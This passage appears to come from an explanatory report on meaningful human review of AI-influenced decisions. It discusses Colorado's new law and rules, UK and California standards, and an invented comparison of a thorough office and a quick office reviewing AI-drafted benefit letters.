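7. **Did reviewers know that someone was checking?** If so, they may have taken more care than usual, as the adjudicators in the Colorado benefits trial may have done.
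8. **What result would have led you to stop or change the review, and when did you write that down?** People who set the standard after seeing the results can nearly always find one that they have met.

### Legal tests of human review

Legislators and regulators mostly ask who the reviewer was, what that person looked at and whether they could have rejected the draft, rather than whether the review changed outcomes.

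The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a new law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets detailed requirements for human review of decisions influenced by AI. An AI output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. People refused a job, a loan or a benefit because of a decision that AI materially influenced can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the AI output. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

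The Act covers decisions about public benefits, but it applies to "a person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a public agency. It also exempts tools used solely to draft or summarise information for human review of administrative processing. Eastmere's system probably wouldn't qualify, because its drafts propose the decision as well as the wording.

The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes their example in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*: a hiring manager interviews each candidate, reads work samples and sees an AI score. Because the manager saw the score, the state presumes it influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the manager independently reviewed other substantial information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the AI output also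 counts as evidence. Staney notes that the rules are not yet final and that a court order has put enforcement on hold.

An earlier version, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, applied the presumption only if the decision was also consistent with the AI output. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption would also cover a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool.

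The objection is correct about measurement. In the Dane County bail trial, judges who hadn't seen the tool's recommendation still matched it about 70% of the time. But a presumption determines who has to produce evidence of influence, not how much influence there was, and only the employer could have collected that evidence. The adopted wording, as Staney quotes it, seems to drop agreement as a condition and rely on whether the employer saw the output. This avoids confusing agreement with influence, but covers more cases.

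The August notice offered two versions of the standard. One listed an independent judgement, recorded by the decision-maker before the AI output was available, as evidence that the output had not influenced the decision. This was the closest either version came to requiring a counterfactual. Crenshaw says the department chose the other version, which focuses on the reviewer's authority, understanding and use of other information. An employer could presumably still offer a recorded first view as evidence of independent review.

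UK law treats a decision with significant effects as solely automated, and requires additional safeguards, if it was made without **meaningful human involvement**. The current provisions came into force on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, gives draft guidance on which decisions they cover in *What is ADM?* (2026). The law firm Keystone Law says the involvement must be active and genuine, and must come from a person who can change the outcome before it takes effect. In an impact assessment of the draft guidance, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

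California's regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, have a similar test. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

An office can meet tests like these without improving its decisions, or fail them while preventing many errors. Here are two more invented offices whose drafts are 10% wrong:

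| | Thorough office | Quick office |
|---|---|---|
| Time per letter | 15 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Reads the claimant's file | Always | Rarely |
| Has authority to change the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts corrected | 2% | 3% |
| Drafts spoiled | 2% | 0% |
| Final error rate | 10% | 7% |

The thorough office has strong evidence that it followed a review process, but its review does not reduce errors on average. Officers in the quick office have learned that the AI often miscalculates housing costs, so they check that figure and sign the letter. They prevent 3 errors per 100 letters, but they would struggle to show that they had independently reviewed substantial information or taken the time to do so.

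Colorado's rules could reward bad corrections. If departures from the AI output help an employer rebut the presumption, managers have a reason to want some on file, and the log won't record whether those decisions were better.

Still, legislators have good reasons to ask about process. An employer can document the process for each decision, while an audit like Eastmere's yields only averages. A claimant whose benefit has stopped gains little from hearing that officers catch 40% of errors, because she needs someone to read her file. She may also be entitled to an answer from a responsible person, whether or not that person makes fewer mistakes than the AI.

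Eastmere's log would supply much of the evidence about both the review process and its effect. The times, file notes and edits document the process in each case, and the saved drafts make it possible to measure the effect. Under the Colorado Act, organisations that use covered systems must keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance. The Act gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples but does not mention drafts, which are needed to check later what the reviewers changed.
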